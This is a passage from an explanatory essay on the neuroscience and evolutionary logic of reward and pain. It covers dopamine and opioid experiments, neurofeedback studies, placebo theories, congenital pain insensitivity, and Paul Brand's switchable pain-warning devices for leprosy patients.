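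False inputs can influence reward. Animals seek out saccharin even though it has no calories. According to Keramati and Gutkin, they do so because its taste makes the brain overestimate how much saccharin will reduce their hunger.

The brain's information about the body can also be wrong. In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, Balduzzi (2026) simulated a body whose energy reserve was separate from its internal signal of that reserve. When Balduzzi froze the signal, the reserve ran down as fast as before, but the body felt nothing by the model's measure. Lowering the signal produced hunger in a body with plenty of energy. These results follow largely from how the model defines feeling, so similar effects in medicine are better evidence. People with long-standing diabetes can lose the warning symptoms of low blood sugar, and hormones that signal an empty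 stomach can make people hungry.

### Liking, wanting and surprise

"Reward" can mean the pleasure an animal gets from something, its motivation to work for more, or the signal it uses to learn what to expect. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the pleasure "liking" and the motivation "wanting". The learning signal is the prediction error, which dopamine neurons seem to carry.

Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, so researchers can measure liking separately from how much a rat eats. In 1989, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine fibres in rats' forebrains. The rats stopped feeding themselves but licked their lips as much as before when researchers put sugar in their mouths, so they apparently still liked food but no longer wanted it.

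Liking seems to depend more on opioids. In 2005 Susana Peciña and Berridge injected a drug that acts on mu opioid receptors into different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region low in the forebrain. In one spot of about a cubic millimetre, the drug made rats lick their lips more when they tasted sugar. Across a much larger area, it made them eat more, but they didn't seem to enjoy the taste more. Researchers have since found a few other small regions where opioids amplify liking.

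Opioids acting in the brainstem reduce pain, while in these small regions they increase pleasure. But the rats already had sugar in their mouths, so the drug strengthened a pleasure that had an outside cause. Hunger may work similarly. Berridge (2014), in *P. T. Young and the Hedonic Control of Eating*, recounts the psychologist Paul Thomas Young's proposal that needs may change which tastes an animal likes rather than control eating directly.

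*Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (Kim, Baratta and colleagues, 2012) reports that dopamine neurons fire faster for only about 200 milliseconds after a reward that is better than expected. Once an animal has learned that a sound predicts cheese, the neurons respond to the sound and much less to the cheese, because the cheese is no longer a surprise.

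Prediction errors limit how much an animal could reward itself by imagination. The error is δ = r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received and V(s) and V(s′) are the rewards expected before and after each step. Suppose that vividly imagining a meal raised a person's expected reward from 0 to 1, just as a real signal of food would. The error would be 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When no meal arrives, the expectation falls back to 0, and the next error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which cancels the gain. The person also learns that imagining meals doesn't lead to meals. If each failure halves the expectation, the next attempt produces an initial error of only 0.5, and the one after that 0.25.

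The argument assumes that the brain treats a thought like any other predictive signal, which may not be true. A daydream can also be pleasant without teaching the daydreamer anything, since liking and prediction error are separate. Still, the argument suggests why wanting more dopamine isn't enough to produce a lasting supply.

### Attempts to raise dopamine on purpose

Neurofeedback shows people a measure of their own brain activity so they can learn to change it. In *Cognitive Neurostimulation*, MacInnes, Dickerson and colleagues (2016) used brain scans to train people to activate the ventral tegmental area (VTA), a small midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. Before training, people's own ways of motivating themselves did not reliably activate the VTA. During training, a thermometer on a screen showed them how active it was. Afterwards, they could sustain the activity without the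 thermometer and without any reward or sign that a reward was coming.

Feedback from the right region seems to have mattered. Neuroscience News reports that the control groups did not learn to raise VTA activity, and that people who received feedback from the nucleus accumbens could not sustain activity there. But a more active VTA is not the same as more pleasure, and according to Duke Today (2016), the team had not tested whether the training changed anyone's behaviour.

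Another experiment suggests that people have some control even without training. In *Neurofeedback-mediated self-regulation of the dopaminergic midbrain*, 15 people received accurate feedback about their midbrain activity and 17 received inverted feedback, which fell when the activity rose. Before receiving any feedback, both groups could raise the activity by using their imagination. Only accurate feedback then improved their control.

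The evidence is mixed on whether people keep the skill once the feedback stops, according to *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*. *Co-Boost*, the protocol for a trial in people addicted to cocaine, cites a pilot study in which regular cocaine users learned to raise their midbrain activity about as well as other people. But a single session had no lasting effect, and users with stronger cravings and heavier past use were worse at activating the VTA by imagining rewards other than drugs. So the people who would benefit most from finding ordinary life more rewarding may find this hardest.

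Brain scans cannot show how much dopamine neurons release. In *Reinforcement learning links spontaneous cortical dopamine impulses to reward*, Foo, Lozada and colleagues (2021) measured dopamine release more directly by implanting cells whose fluorescence changes when dopamine is present. In the somatosensory cortex of untrained mice, dopamine rose briefly about once every two minutes, with no obvious trigger.

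Foo and colleagues then gave nine mice a drop of sugar water whenever their dopamine rose above a threshold. The threshold rose slightly after each success and slowly fell when the mice failed to reach it. The sugar was their only feedback. On the first day of training, their dopamine stayed about the same. By the second day, the background level had risen, and the dopamine impulses were larger and more frequent. They lasted about 43 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds in untrained mice. The impulses also began about 5 seconds before the mice licked for sugar, whereas before training they had begun 11 seconds after licking.

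When the researchers stopped giving sugar, the rise in dopamine disappeared. It returned in the three mice that later received the reward again. Three other mice received sugar at random times and showed no rise, so sugar alone does not explain the effect. Expecting sugar might explain some of it, because dopamine often rises before an expected reward. A mouse that came to expect sugar could therefore earn more of it without directly controlling its dopamine.

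If dopamine were a sufficient reward by itself, mice that could produce it at will should have kept producing it without the sugar. Perhaps the impulses were too small, or the somatosensory cortex was the wrong place for them. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward* reports that natural dopamine fluctuations in part of the striatum did change how often mice repeated particular movements as they explored. A learning model designed to maximise dopamine reproduced much of this behaviour. But influencing which movement comes next is a much weaker effect than producing reward on demand.

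The largest of these human experiments, reported in *Upregulation of reward mesolimbic activity and immune response to vaccination* (Lubianiker, Koren and colleagues, January 2026), tested whether activating the reward system could strengthen the immune response to a vaccine. Of the 85 healthy participants, 34 trained with feedback on activity in the VTA and nucleus accumbens, 34 trained with feedback on brain networks unrelated to reward, and 17 had no training. Those who trained chose their own mental strategies, such as remembering a trip, and saw a score after each attempt. Everyone then received a hepatitis B vaccine.

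Lubianiker and colleagues found that VTA activity increased over the sessions, but not significantly more in people who received feedback from the reward system than in those who received it from elsewhere in the brain. Among the 60 trained people in the main analysis, those with a larger increase in VTA activity also had a larger rise in antibodies (r = 0.31, p = 0.018), a correlation that accounts for about a tenth of the variation in that rise. Antibody levels did not differ significantly between the groups.

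The comparison between randomly assigned groups therefore provides no evidence that targeted training improved the vaccine response. Both trained groups had raised VTA activity, so the correlation might reflect a real effect of that activity, or some other difference between the people who raised it. Lubianiker and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. For example, success at raising activity in the control networks did not predict antibodies. In an exploratory analysis, people with high VTA activity more often used looking forward to something as a strategy. This fits the idea that dopamine tracks expected reward, but the study doesn't show whether anyone could keep up such an expectation for long.

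### Drugs as a way round the gate

In 1997 Randolph Nesse and Berridge argued that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as the syringe, are too new for evolution to have prepared people for them. Drugs act on old brain mechanisms and bypass the systems that normally assess whether something is good for the animal. A drug that produces pleasure falsely signals that the animal has gained something useful. A drug that removes bad feelings can disable a useful defence, although Nesse and Berridge thought blocking such defences was often safe.

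In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) let mice press a lever to activate dopamine neurons with laser light. The mice did not slow down over time, as mice pressing for food do when they fill up. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some mice kept stimulating their dopamine neurons even when each press also shocked their feet. As with Olds and Milner's electrode, the reward did not depend on the state of the body, so satisfying a need could not reduce it.

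When Rossi and colleagues changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice changed how fast they pressed, which suggests they were trying to keep the stimulation at a particular rate.

A bypass may also affect learning. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs increase the brain's prediction error signal, which normally tracks the difference between received and expected reward, by an amount that expectation cannot cancel. An animal stops learning about food once it fully expects the reward. But if a drug always produces an error of at least 1 and the animal learns from half of each error, the value it assigns to the drug rises by at least 0.5 with every dose.

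In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that when rats had already learned that one signal predicted cocaine, it blocked them from learning about a second, just as it would with food. This should not happen if cocaine is always a surprise. Cocaine therefore seems to become at least partly expected, and its pull must have other causes as well. One possibility, which Nesse and Berridge discuss, is that drugs can increase wanting without increasing liking, so people go on taking a drug they no longer enjoy.

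The brain also adapts to drugs, which partly corrects the false signal. Sterling (2018), in *Predictive regulation and human design*, explains that nicotine, alcohol, cocaine and opiates release dopamine directly or make it last longer, and that the reward circuits develop tolerance, adjusting until they require higher doses.

Some tolerance is learned. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the animals' temperature fell sharply. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The signal now triggered a response that warmed the body in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the animals learned this response because it kept them closer to their set point.

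This correction can fail when the usual signals are missing. In 1982 Shepard Siegel and colleagues gave a large dose of heroin to rats that were used to the drug. About twice as many died when they received it in an unfamiliar place as when they received it in their usual one. A person can also overcome tolerance by taking more of the drug. The body then adapts further, and stopping becomes unpleasant because the body continues to compensate for a drug that is no longer there.

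Sterling thinks a similar process drives much modern overconsumption. In his view, evolution adapted the reward system to small, varied satisfactions. Where comfort and routine have removed most pleasant surprises, the easiest way to get another is to have more of the same thing, and people then come to expect the larger amount. His argument follows from the theory of prediction errors, but he applies it to obesity and the whole consumer economy with little direct evidence. He also treats a pulse of dopamine as a pulse of satisfaction, although the rats that lost their dopamine still seemed to enjoy sugar.

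### How the control of reward compares with the control of pain

Pain and reward both depend on the state of the body and on competing needs, and opioids affect both. Researchers understand the circuits that control pain better than those that control reward, and they have found no single relay for reward comparable to the RVM. Hunger, taste, opioids and dopamine affect reward at different points. Most of the experiments that separate liking from wanting were done in rodents.

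Expecting a pill to relieve pain often brings some relief, but expecting a reward reduces the dopamine response when it arrives. Expectation can still increase pleasure. In 2008 Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave the same wine at two stated prices to 20 people, who said they enjoyed it more when they thought it was expensive. As in the experiments with opioids and sugar, though, they had something real to taste.

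An emergency can suppress pain almost completely, but no ordinary state is known to make a sated animal enjoy food as much as a starving one does. How much reward a person could produce by practice is less clear. The neurofeedback studies are small and measure brain activity rather than pleasure, and even the most recent trial found no significant difference in VTA activity between real and control feedback. Some of the apparent difference between pain and reward may also reflect uneven research, since pain has been studied for decades through clinical trials and experiments with naloxone, while researchers have only recently begun to test deliberate control of reward.

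## Evolutionary explanations: when suppressing pain pays

A sugar pill contains nothing that relieves pain, so if taking one reduces someone's pain, the relief must come from their own body. In *Great Expectations*, Humphrey (2000) asked why that relief had not come sooner. He argued that relief and recovery have drawbacks, and that people evolved to hold both back until circumstances make them worthwhile.

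### Why wait for a sugar pill?

Humphrey begins with premises he expects everyone to accept. Other things being equal, it is better to be well than ill. People have a considerable ability to cure themselves, but sometimes they use it only after someone else prompts them, for example with a placebo. He concludes that something was inhibiting the cure until the placebo released it.

If this pattern is not an accident, the inhibition must have been useful before the placebo and less useful afterwards. Either staying ill had a benefit or recovering had a drawback, and the placebo changed that trade-off.

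Humphrey's argument relies heavily on the assumption that the pattern is no accident. Evolution leaves organisms with many features that have no use, and a response to sugar pills could be one of them. The argument also requires that placebos release a real ability to recover. Humphrey's most striking case is a woman whose abdominal cancer disappeared after she refused chemotherapy and took up dieting, exercise and "positive thinking". A single case can't show that her thoughts contributed to her recovery. Steinkopf (2015), in *The Signaling Theory of Symptoms*, notes that a placebo may reduce the pain of cancer but cannot cure the disease. Pain relief supports Humphrey's argument much better, since the naloxone experiments show that placebos can release the body's own opioids.

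Humphrey thought that responding to placebos was a side effect of a system for managing the body's resources, and not necessarily useful in itself. He compared this system to a hospital administrator who must save money and free up beds as well as cure patients. According to *An enactive account of placebo effects*, he called it the "health governor" in later work with John Skoyles.

### Cheap defences and expensive cures

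Some symptoms are the body's own defences. Pain makes people rest an injury, fever helps them fight an infection and vomiting removes toxins. The main drawback of relieving such a symptom is the loss of protection, because the relief itself can require almost no resources. Humphrey points out that stopping pain may take only some nerve signals down the spinal cord or a small amount of endogenous opioids.

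Healing a wound or fighting an infection uses up resources. Humphrey cites evidence that animals lose weight when researchers stimulate their immune systems, unless the animals get extra food. An immune response also requires scarce nutrients and can damage the body's own tissues. Nelson (2004), in *Seasonal immune function and sickness responses*, reports that starving bumblebees are more likely to die if they mount an immune response.

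The body may have reason to delay relieving pain or fighting an infection, because an injured person may still need the pain and a sick person may need the energy for something worse. Humphrey gives the example of a hunter with a sprained ankle. If the hunter is chasing a gazelle, pain should stop the chase, because losing the gazelle matters less than damaging the ankle further. If a lion is chasing the hunter, the pain should be suppressed, because stopping would probably be fatal.

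### Hope as a common signal

For nearly everyone, good company, regular meals and sunshine usually make it safer to do without pain and to spend energy on recovery. Humphrey suggests that people may have inherited a response to these conditions. But nobody could inherit a separate response to every belief, such as the belief that a particular pink pill cures headaches.

He therefore proposes that beliefs act through hope and despair. A person may expect to recover because a treatment worked before, because it seems likely to work, or because a trusted doctor recommends it. Each belief produces the same feeling, hope, which acts on pain and the immune system in much the same way in everyone.

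Hope can't be the only way expectations relieve pain, however. A placebo cream can relieve one hand and leave the other hurting, whereas a general feeling of hope should relieve both. At least some expectations must affect pain in specific parts of the body.

Humphrey's main evidence for the role of hope comes from the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who was interested in American bomber crews in the Second World War. The crews suffered heavy losses and many stress-related illnesses, but coped much better once they knew they would fly only forty missions. Breznitz tested the effect of a known end point by asking two groups of people to keep a hand in ice-cold water. The test ended after four minutes for both groups, but he told only one of them this in advance. In that group, 60% lasted the full four minutes, compared with 30% in the other.

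Humphrey suspected that the water also hurt the first group less, but Breznitz did not report how much pain they felt. People who know that only a minute remains have a good reason to put up with the same pain a little longer. The experiment shows that expectation affects endurance, which is weaker evidence for Humphrey's theory than a reduction in pain would have been.

### Justified and unjustified relief

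A placebo response can harm a patient whose hope of recovery is mistaken. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with an infection a real antibiotic. The patient expects to recover soon, so her body can safely relax some of its defences and put more resources into fighting the infection. Humphrey calls this a justified placebo response. If the pill is fake, her body makes the same adjustments, but the response is unjustified. Her fever might fall too early, or she might use up reserves she will need later.

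Humphrey regards the unjustified response as a biological mistake that evolution could not easily prevent, because anyone who can learn from experience, reasoning or other people can also be misled by them. He adds that fake treatments were probably rare for most of human prehistory, so the mistake would have done little harm.

Pain relief has the same danger. If a useless remedy makes a bad back hurt less, the person may injure it further. But Humphrey also thinks the system is sometimes too cautious, particularly for people who now have plenty of food and medical care. Even a false hope might give them relief that would have been safe without it.

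### A model of how much effort to spend

Trimmer, Marshall and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the placebo effect from an evolutionary perspective*, turned Humphrey's argument into simple mathematical models. In one of them, u is the effort an animal puts into fighting a disease, from 0 to 1, and a is the quality of its environment. More effort lowers D, the death rate from the disease. It also raises M, the death rate from other causes such as starvation and predators, because it leaves less energy for avoiding them. The formulas are

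D = (1 − u)² / 10

M = (1 + u) / (20a)

and the best level of effort is the one that makes D + M as small as possible. A little calculus gives this as u = 1 − 1/(4a). In a poor environment, with a = 0.4, the best effort is about 0.38. In a better one, with a = 0.8, it is about 0.69. An animal should therefore fight a disease harder when it has reason to think that its surroundings have improved.

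Under the same formulas, a placebo could do harm while appearing to work. Suppose the environment is poor (a = 0.4), but a placebo makes a patient respond as if it were good (a = 0.8). The death rate from the disease falls from 0.039 to 0.010, but the total death rate rises from 0.211 to 0.221 because the patient is now more vulnerable to everything else. Now suppose the environment is good but the patient's body responds as if it were poor, like Humphrey's well-fed modern person with an overcautious system. A placebo that corrects this error lowers the total death rate from 0.125 to 0.115.

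According to University of Bristol's *New insights into placebo effect*, changes in how demanding recovery appears, or in the value of being well, can also produce a placebo effect in the models. Patients' belief that a pill will help the body fight should increase the body's effort to heal, while believing that the pill will cure them on its own could reduce that effort and make them worse. Pete Trimmer, who led the research, concluded that waiting for a useless pill is not optimal, but that responding to cues in general is useful.

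The models deal mainly with immune responses. Suppressing pain takes very little energy, so the trade-off is between risking further injury and letting pain interfere with responding to a danger or pursuing an opportunity.

### Hamsters in winter light

Siberian hamsters are the best-known animal example of this theory. Business Standard reported that they did not fight an infection when the lights above their cages imitated winter, but mounted a full immune response when the lights imitated summer.

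Ohio State University's *Symptoms Of Illness Less Severe In Hamsters During Winter, Study Finds* (2002) describes an experiment in which researchers kept half of 64 male hamsters in 14 hours of light a day and the other half in 10. They injected all of them with material from the cell walls of dead bacteria, which provokes an immune response without causing an infection. Both groups developed similarly high fevers, but the fevers lasted 11 hours in the long-day hamsters and about 6.5 hours in the short-day hamsters. The short-day hamsters were eating normally within a day, while the long-day hamsters were still eating less than usual after two days. The short-day hamsters also had lower levels of two cytokines, molecules that help coordinate immune responses.

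The researchers did not know whether the weaker response would make a real infection harder to fight, but other results suggest that it might not. Nelson, one of the researchers, reports that short days increase the number of several kinds of white blood cell in the hamsters' blood. Short-day hamsters are also more likely to survive a large dose of the bacterial material, possibly because they produce less of the inflammation that can kill them. Bilbo, Dhabhar and colleagues (2002), in *Short day lengths augment stress-induced leukocyte trafficking*, found that stress boosts immune defences in the skin more when days are short. Winter light therefore seems to change which defences the hamsters use.

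It is also unclear how much of the change comes from anticipating winter. Hamsters weigh less in short days, and *Body mass affects seasonal variation in sickness* suggests that an animal's energy stores may limit the strength of its sickness response. A thin hamster might cut a fever short because it has less stored energy.

The experiment shows that a cue can change a physically demanding defence even when food and temperature stay the same. But day length acts through the hormone melatonin, so the hamsters need not have believed or hoped anything. The result also conflicts with Humphrey's prediction that conditions such as winter darkness should make it more useful to keep showing symptoms, since the hamsters in winter light recovered their appetites sooner.

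### The smoke detector principle

Humphrey's theory and Trimmer's models explain why relief might depend on circumstances. They don't explain why so much pain seems unnecessary in the first place. The smoke detector principle, which attributes this to the low cost of a false alarm, can also say how many false alarms to expect. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal that hears a noise and must decide whether to run. Let C be the cost of running, H the harm if a predator is there and the animal stays, and p the probability that a predator is there. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever

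p > C / H

If running uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal that hears a noise should run whenever the chance that a lion made it is above 1%. At exactly 1%, 99 out of 100 escapes are unnecessary, even though the animal is responding as well as it can. The overall share of false alarms would be lower, because louder noises are more likely to come from lions. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* uses more extreme figures, 300 kilocalories for running and 300,000 for an attack, which put the threshold at one in a thousand.

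Most defences give only partial protection. In *What's Your Law?*, Nesse (2004) therefore gives the more general rule that a defence is worthwhile when it does less harm than it can be expected to prevent. Pain, unlike running away, also comes in degrees, so the best amount is the level beyond which any more would do the animal more harm than the further injury it prevented.

This helps explain why painkillers are usually safe. Most of the pain they remove was a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. But Nesse and Schulkin report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster.

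Under this rule, reassurance could also relieve pain. Suppose pain is worthwhile only when the estimated chance of a serious injury is above 1%. If a trusted doctor says nothing is broken and the estimate falls from 5% to 0.5%, pain is no longer worthwhile. Humphrey would call the relief justified if the doctor is right.

### A threshold for suppressing pain

Suppressing pain also has drawbacks, so similar reasoning gives a threshold for when the benefits outweigh them. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

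An injured animal faces a probability q that a predator will attack. Pain makes it limp, which reduces its chance of escaping an attack by 0.3. If it fails to escape, it loses all its future reproduction, which counts as 1 unit of fitness. Suppressing the pain removes the limp, but costs 0.02 of fitness in further injury whether or not the attack comes. The net gain from suppression is

0.3q − 0.02

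Suppression therefore benefits the animal when q is greater than 0.02 / 0.3, or about 0.067. If the chance of attack is 0.2, the animal gains 0.06 from its better chance of escape and loses 0.02 from the injury, a net gain of 0.04. If the chance is only 0.01, it loses 0.017 overall.

The threshold depends on the injury. If running on a badly broken leg would reduce fitness by 0.1, the chance of attack would have to exceed a third for suppressing the pain to increase fitness. If running would reduce fitness by more than 0.3, the animal should not suppress the pain even when an attack is certain.

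The example also shows why gating pain can be better than always feeling less of it. Suppose the chance of attack is 0.2 on one day in ten and zero on the other nine, and that the gains and losses simply add up. An animal that always suppresses its pain gains 0.04 on the dangerous day and loses 0.02 on each of the others, a net loss of 0.14. An animal that suppresses pain only on the dangerous day gains 0.04 overall. Natural selection should favour the second animal, as long as it can recognise the dangerous day and loses less than 0.04 by having the gate.

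Suppressing pain, like running from a noise, should often turn out to be unnecessary. At the threshold of 0.067, no attack follows in 14 cases out of 15. This might be why a film of combat could reduce pain in veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. But the formula does not explain why a mild or distant threat can make pain worse, because below the threshold it predicts only that the animal should leave its pain unchanged. A fuller model would have to include the benefits of extra sensitivity, such as the injured squid's better survival.

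### Symptoms as signals to helpers

Steinkopf thinks that Humphrey's theory fits the medical evidence poorly. Humphrey expected hope to strengthen immune responses, but placebos mostly reduce symptoms such as pain and swelling, many of which are part of an immune response or closely related to one. Dylan Evans made a similar objection in 2003 and argued that placebos suppress immune activity, which keeps the body from using resources unnecessarily. He found more evidence that conditioning could weaken immune responses than that it could strengthen them.

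It is also uncertain whether hope can affect the immune system without such conditioning. Albring, Wendt and colleagues (2012), in *Placebo Effects on the Immune Response in Humans*, treated learned immune suppression as established but left open whether verbal expectation alone has an effect. The disagreement matters less for pain, because Humphrey and Evans both expect a placebo to reduce pain.

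Steinkopf's own theory is based on people helping the sick. In hunter-gatherer societies, group members bring food to those too ill to find their own. A person in obvious pain is more likely to get this help, so natural selection may have made visible symptoms stronger than protection alone requires. Once help arrives, the extra pain is no longer useful and can fade. On this account, a placebo works because it is a sign that someone is taking care of the patient.

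Steinkopf argues that the drawbacks of symptoms keep people from constantly exaggerating pain to get free food. Fever uses energy, and a sick person misses chances to mate, make friends and gain status. Showing symptoms should therefore be worthwhile only for someone who really needs help.

The theory makes several predictions that Humphrey's does not. Symptoms should be stronger when people who might help are present than when the patient is alone, and should weaken once those people start helping. They should be stronger still when several patients compete for few helpers. The effect should apply to things others can notice, such as fever or signs of pain, and not to the number of antibodies in the blood. Steinkopf admits that this last prediction is hard to test, because visible and invisible parts of an immune response tend to rise and fall together.

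Steinkopf's most direct evidence is a 1988 study of swelling after dental treatment. An ultrasound device reduced the swelling even when it was switched off, but only if another person applied it rather than the patient. The signalling theory predicts this, but patients may also have had more confidence in the device when an expert used it, and then Humphrey's theory predicts the same result.

Another study may distinguish between the theories slightly better. Placebo pain relief was greatest when people saw a happy face, smaller when they saw a sad one, and smallest when they saw a neutral one. A sad face gives a patient little reason for hope, but it may show that someone sympathises. But Steinkopf offered this interpretation after the result was known, and could have explained a different result just as easily.

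Company can also weaken symptoms. Male zebra finches with artificially provoked immune systems looked ill when housed alone but not in a group, and their symptoms disappeared when a female was present. This is consistent with Steinkopf's theory, which predicts that animals signal for help only in species that care for their sick. But the finches' behavior fits Humphrey's idea better, because a male that rests when a female is nearby may miss a chance to mate.

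The signalling theory also leaves much of the brain's ability to suppress pain unexplained. A rat that stops feeling a wound during an attack has received no help, and neither has a mouse that crosses to a chamber where it expects less heat. Steinkopf attributes most placebo effects in animals to conditioning. The theory may therefore explain why human pain is so sensitive to care, but the ability to suppress pain must have another origin.

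### Placebos as side effects of anticipation

Placebo relief may not require a special system for weighing the drawbacks of healing. Harvey and Beedie (2017), in *Studying placebo effects in model organisms will help us understand them*, treat it as a case of phenotypic plasticity, an organism's ability to develop or behave differently in different conditions. Organisms respond to cues that have reliably predicted something in the past. A placebo effect occurs when an organism responds to such a cue even though the cue is no longer predictive.

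Nesse explains that a sweet taste makes the pancreas release insulin before any sugar reaches the blood, which normally keeps blood sugar steadier. If the taste comes from an artificial sweetener, no sugar follows, and the insulin lowers blood sugar when it should not. We don't need to assume that the response to sweeteners evolved because it was useful. Conditioned placebo relief could be a similar error.

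This account predicts placebo-like effects in animals with simple nervous systems, whether or not those animals can hope or have others to help them. Harvey and Beedie say that researchers have observed such effects in worms and flies, and that existing studies of these animals may already contain useful evidence. The account also fits the relief that people got from the "antibiotic" injections after two days on a real painkiller.

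Humphrey also regards responses to fake treatments as a side effect, but his account differs on what evolved. If the brain only learns which cues come before relief, a placebo should work equally well whether or not the person still needs the pain. It should work less well when moving the injured part would be dangerous if the brain also weighs the risks of relief. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same training with a painkiller and then varying how much protection the injury seems to need.

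### Explanations fitted to known results

Humphrey derived his theory from the existence of placebo effects and then offered them as evidence for it, remarking that "the circle is closed". But a theory built to explain a fact gains little support from that fact. It needs to predict something else, such as when a placebo will fail.

Humphrey's theory makes pain hard to predict because both danger and safety can reduce it. The hunter escaping from a lion needs to run, and the patient in good hands no longer needs pain for protection. Beecher's soldiers, who were safe in hospital and often felt little pain, fit the second case well. But Bolles and Fanselow expected pain to return once an animal was safe. Both could be right if pain depends on whether anyone else is looking after the injury. Unless researchers specify such conditions in advance, the theory can accommodate almost any result.

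The idea has changed little since 2000. In an April 2026 article for a general audience, the biologist Philip Starks describes some researchers' proposal that a caregiver's reassurance signals to the body when it is safe to invest in healing. He also cites a study in which owners of dogs with osteoarthritis reported improvement about 57% of the time when the dogs had received only a placebo, although the dogs may not have improved. If caregivers can mistakenly perceive recovery, some of the self-cure these theories are meant to explain may never have happened.

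The claim that suppressing pain can be advantageous has better support than any of the theories about placebos. Evidence from people who cannot feel pain and from animals under attack suggests that pain protects the body but suppressing it can sometimes help. Natural selection can also act on pain sensitivity, since Nesse and Schulkin report that genetic differences account for about 40% of its variation among people. Someone who is very sensitive to heat may be fairly insensitive to pressure, so evolution may have adjusted the thresholds for different kinds of pain separately.

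A direct test would require measuring how much an injury's pain reduces an animal's chance of escape, and how much more damage the animal suffers when it feels no pain. Researchers could then predict the level of danger at which the animal should start to suppress pain, and see whether it does.

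## Why pain cannot be switched off at will

An automatic gate can suppress an animal's pain when the danger of attack is high enough to make this worthwhile. A switch under the animal's own control might be more useful, because it would also work in situations that the animal's inherited cues don't cover. Nobody has tested such a switch in animals, but some people are born unable to feel pain, and around 1970 a surgeon in Louisiana built an artificial pain system that its wearers could disconnect.

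### People who do not feel pain

The best-understood form of congenital insensitivity to pain comes from mutations in SCN9A, the gene for the sodium channel Nav1.7, which helps nociceptive neurons fire. People who inherit two broken copies feel no pain from injuries. *A novel human pain insensitivity disorder caused by a point mutation in ZFHX2* reports that people with the most extreme insensitivity may bite off their fingertips, lips or tongue and often break bones.

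People born with congenital insensitivity to pain have never learned from pain, but an adult who could switch it off would have. After twenty years of learning what causes injury, that adult might safely spend an hour without pain. Some people born with the condition even manage a lifetime without it. *Case Report: Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who as a child had burned herself, injured her corneas and tongue, and had some fairly minor fractures, but who had no other notable medical problems. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she called pain and that resembled the pain of nerve damage. Her brain could evidently still produce pain, although injuries had never caused her any.

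People without the sodium channel Nav1.7 may be insensitive to pain partly because their own opioids suppress it continuously. Minett, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Endogenous opioids contribute to insensitivity to pain in humans and mice*, found that the sensory neurons of mice without Nav1.7 make more of the opioid enkephalin. In *A central mechanism of analgesia in mice and humans lacking the sodium channel NaV1.7*, injecting naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, around the spinal cord reversed 76% of these mice's insensitivity to heat. Naloxone also partly restores pain in people with the condition. However, *Painful and painless mutations of SCN9A and SCN11A voltage-gated sodium channels* notes that rats without the channel did not show the change in opioids.

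Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has a different mutation. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide concentrations and pain insensitivity* reports that at 66 she needed no painkillers after a normally painful hand operation. She had cut and burned herself throughout her life without pain, and the wounds healed quickly. She is missing part of FAAH-OUT, a stretch of DNA near the gene FAAH, and carries a common variant that makes FAAH less active. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like molecule the body makes, and her blood contained unusually high levels of it.

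The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, adds that Cameron broke her arm roller-skating as a child and got no treatment until it had set at an odd angle. As an adult, she put off treatment for a damaged hip until it was almost too late. But she is also unusually forgetful, and people with the common FAAH variant tend to be carefree, so the absence of pain may not be the only reason her injuries went untreated. Gwern also describes an Italian family, the Marsilis, who feel pain only briefly. They break bones and have many scars but avoid the worst injuries, so even brief pain seems to protect them somewhat.

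### Brand's warning devices

Paul Brand treated people with leprosy, which can destroy the nerves of the hands and feet. The disease often begins after childhood; the best-known patient at his hospital in Carville, Louisiana, was diagnosed at 31. Unlike people born unable to feel pain, such patients had felt it for years.

In his memoir *The Gift Nobody Wants*, Brand (1993) recalls using a heat-sensitive camera to find inflammation before a wound appeared. He showed a patient, José, a hot spot on his smallest toe and warned him that he might lose the toe. José sold furniture and feared that ugly orthopaedic shoes would reveal his disease, so he refused to wear them. Over the next few years he lost most of the bone in his toes.

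The warnings worked better once the hospital organised patients' lives around them. Staff checked hands and feet regularly, taught patients to look for injuries and found other work for those at risk. Surgeons at Carville had performed 27 amputations in the six years before this campaign, and they performed none over the next few years. Information can therefore replace some of the protection that pain gives, at least in a hospital with almost as many staff as patients.

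Brand's team also tried to build a substitute for pain. They put pressure and temperature sensors in gloves and socks and connected them to a device like a hearing aid. The device hummed at normal pressures, buzzed at slight danger and made a piercing sound at real danger. Patients who were turning a screwdriver too hard heard the alarm and kept turning it. Blinking lights failed too, so the team replaced the sounds with an electric shock to the armpit, where patients could still feel pain.

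One of the most conscientious volunteers, Charles, wore the shock device while he repaired a motorcycle. When he pulled hard on a rusted bolt, the shock made him jerk back. He reached under his arm and disconnected a wire, forced the bolt loose, then reconnected the wire. Brand decided that no system could succeed if patients could switch it off, and he abandoned the project after spending five years and more than a million dollars on it.

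This story is limited evidence about how people would treat natural pain. Brand doesn't report how often patients ignored the alarms, and ignoring them was sometimes sensible because short circuits caused false alarms. The shock in the armpit also felt like punishment for breaking a rule rather than a sign that the hand was injured. And the sensors had fixed thresholds, whereas an infected finger can become ten times more sensitive than usual. People might pay more attention to natural pain, even if they could turn it off.

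Charles reconnected the wire, so he presumably wanted the protection in general and removed it only when it got in his way. The shock hurt, but that was not enough to protect him because he could switch it off.

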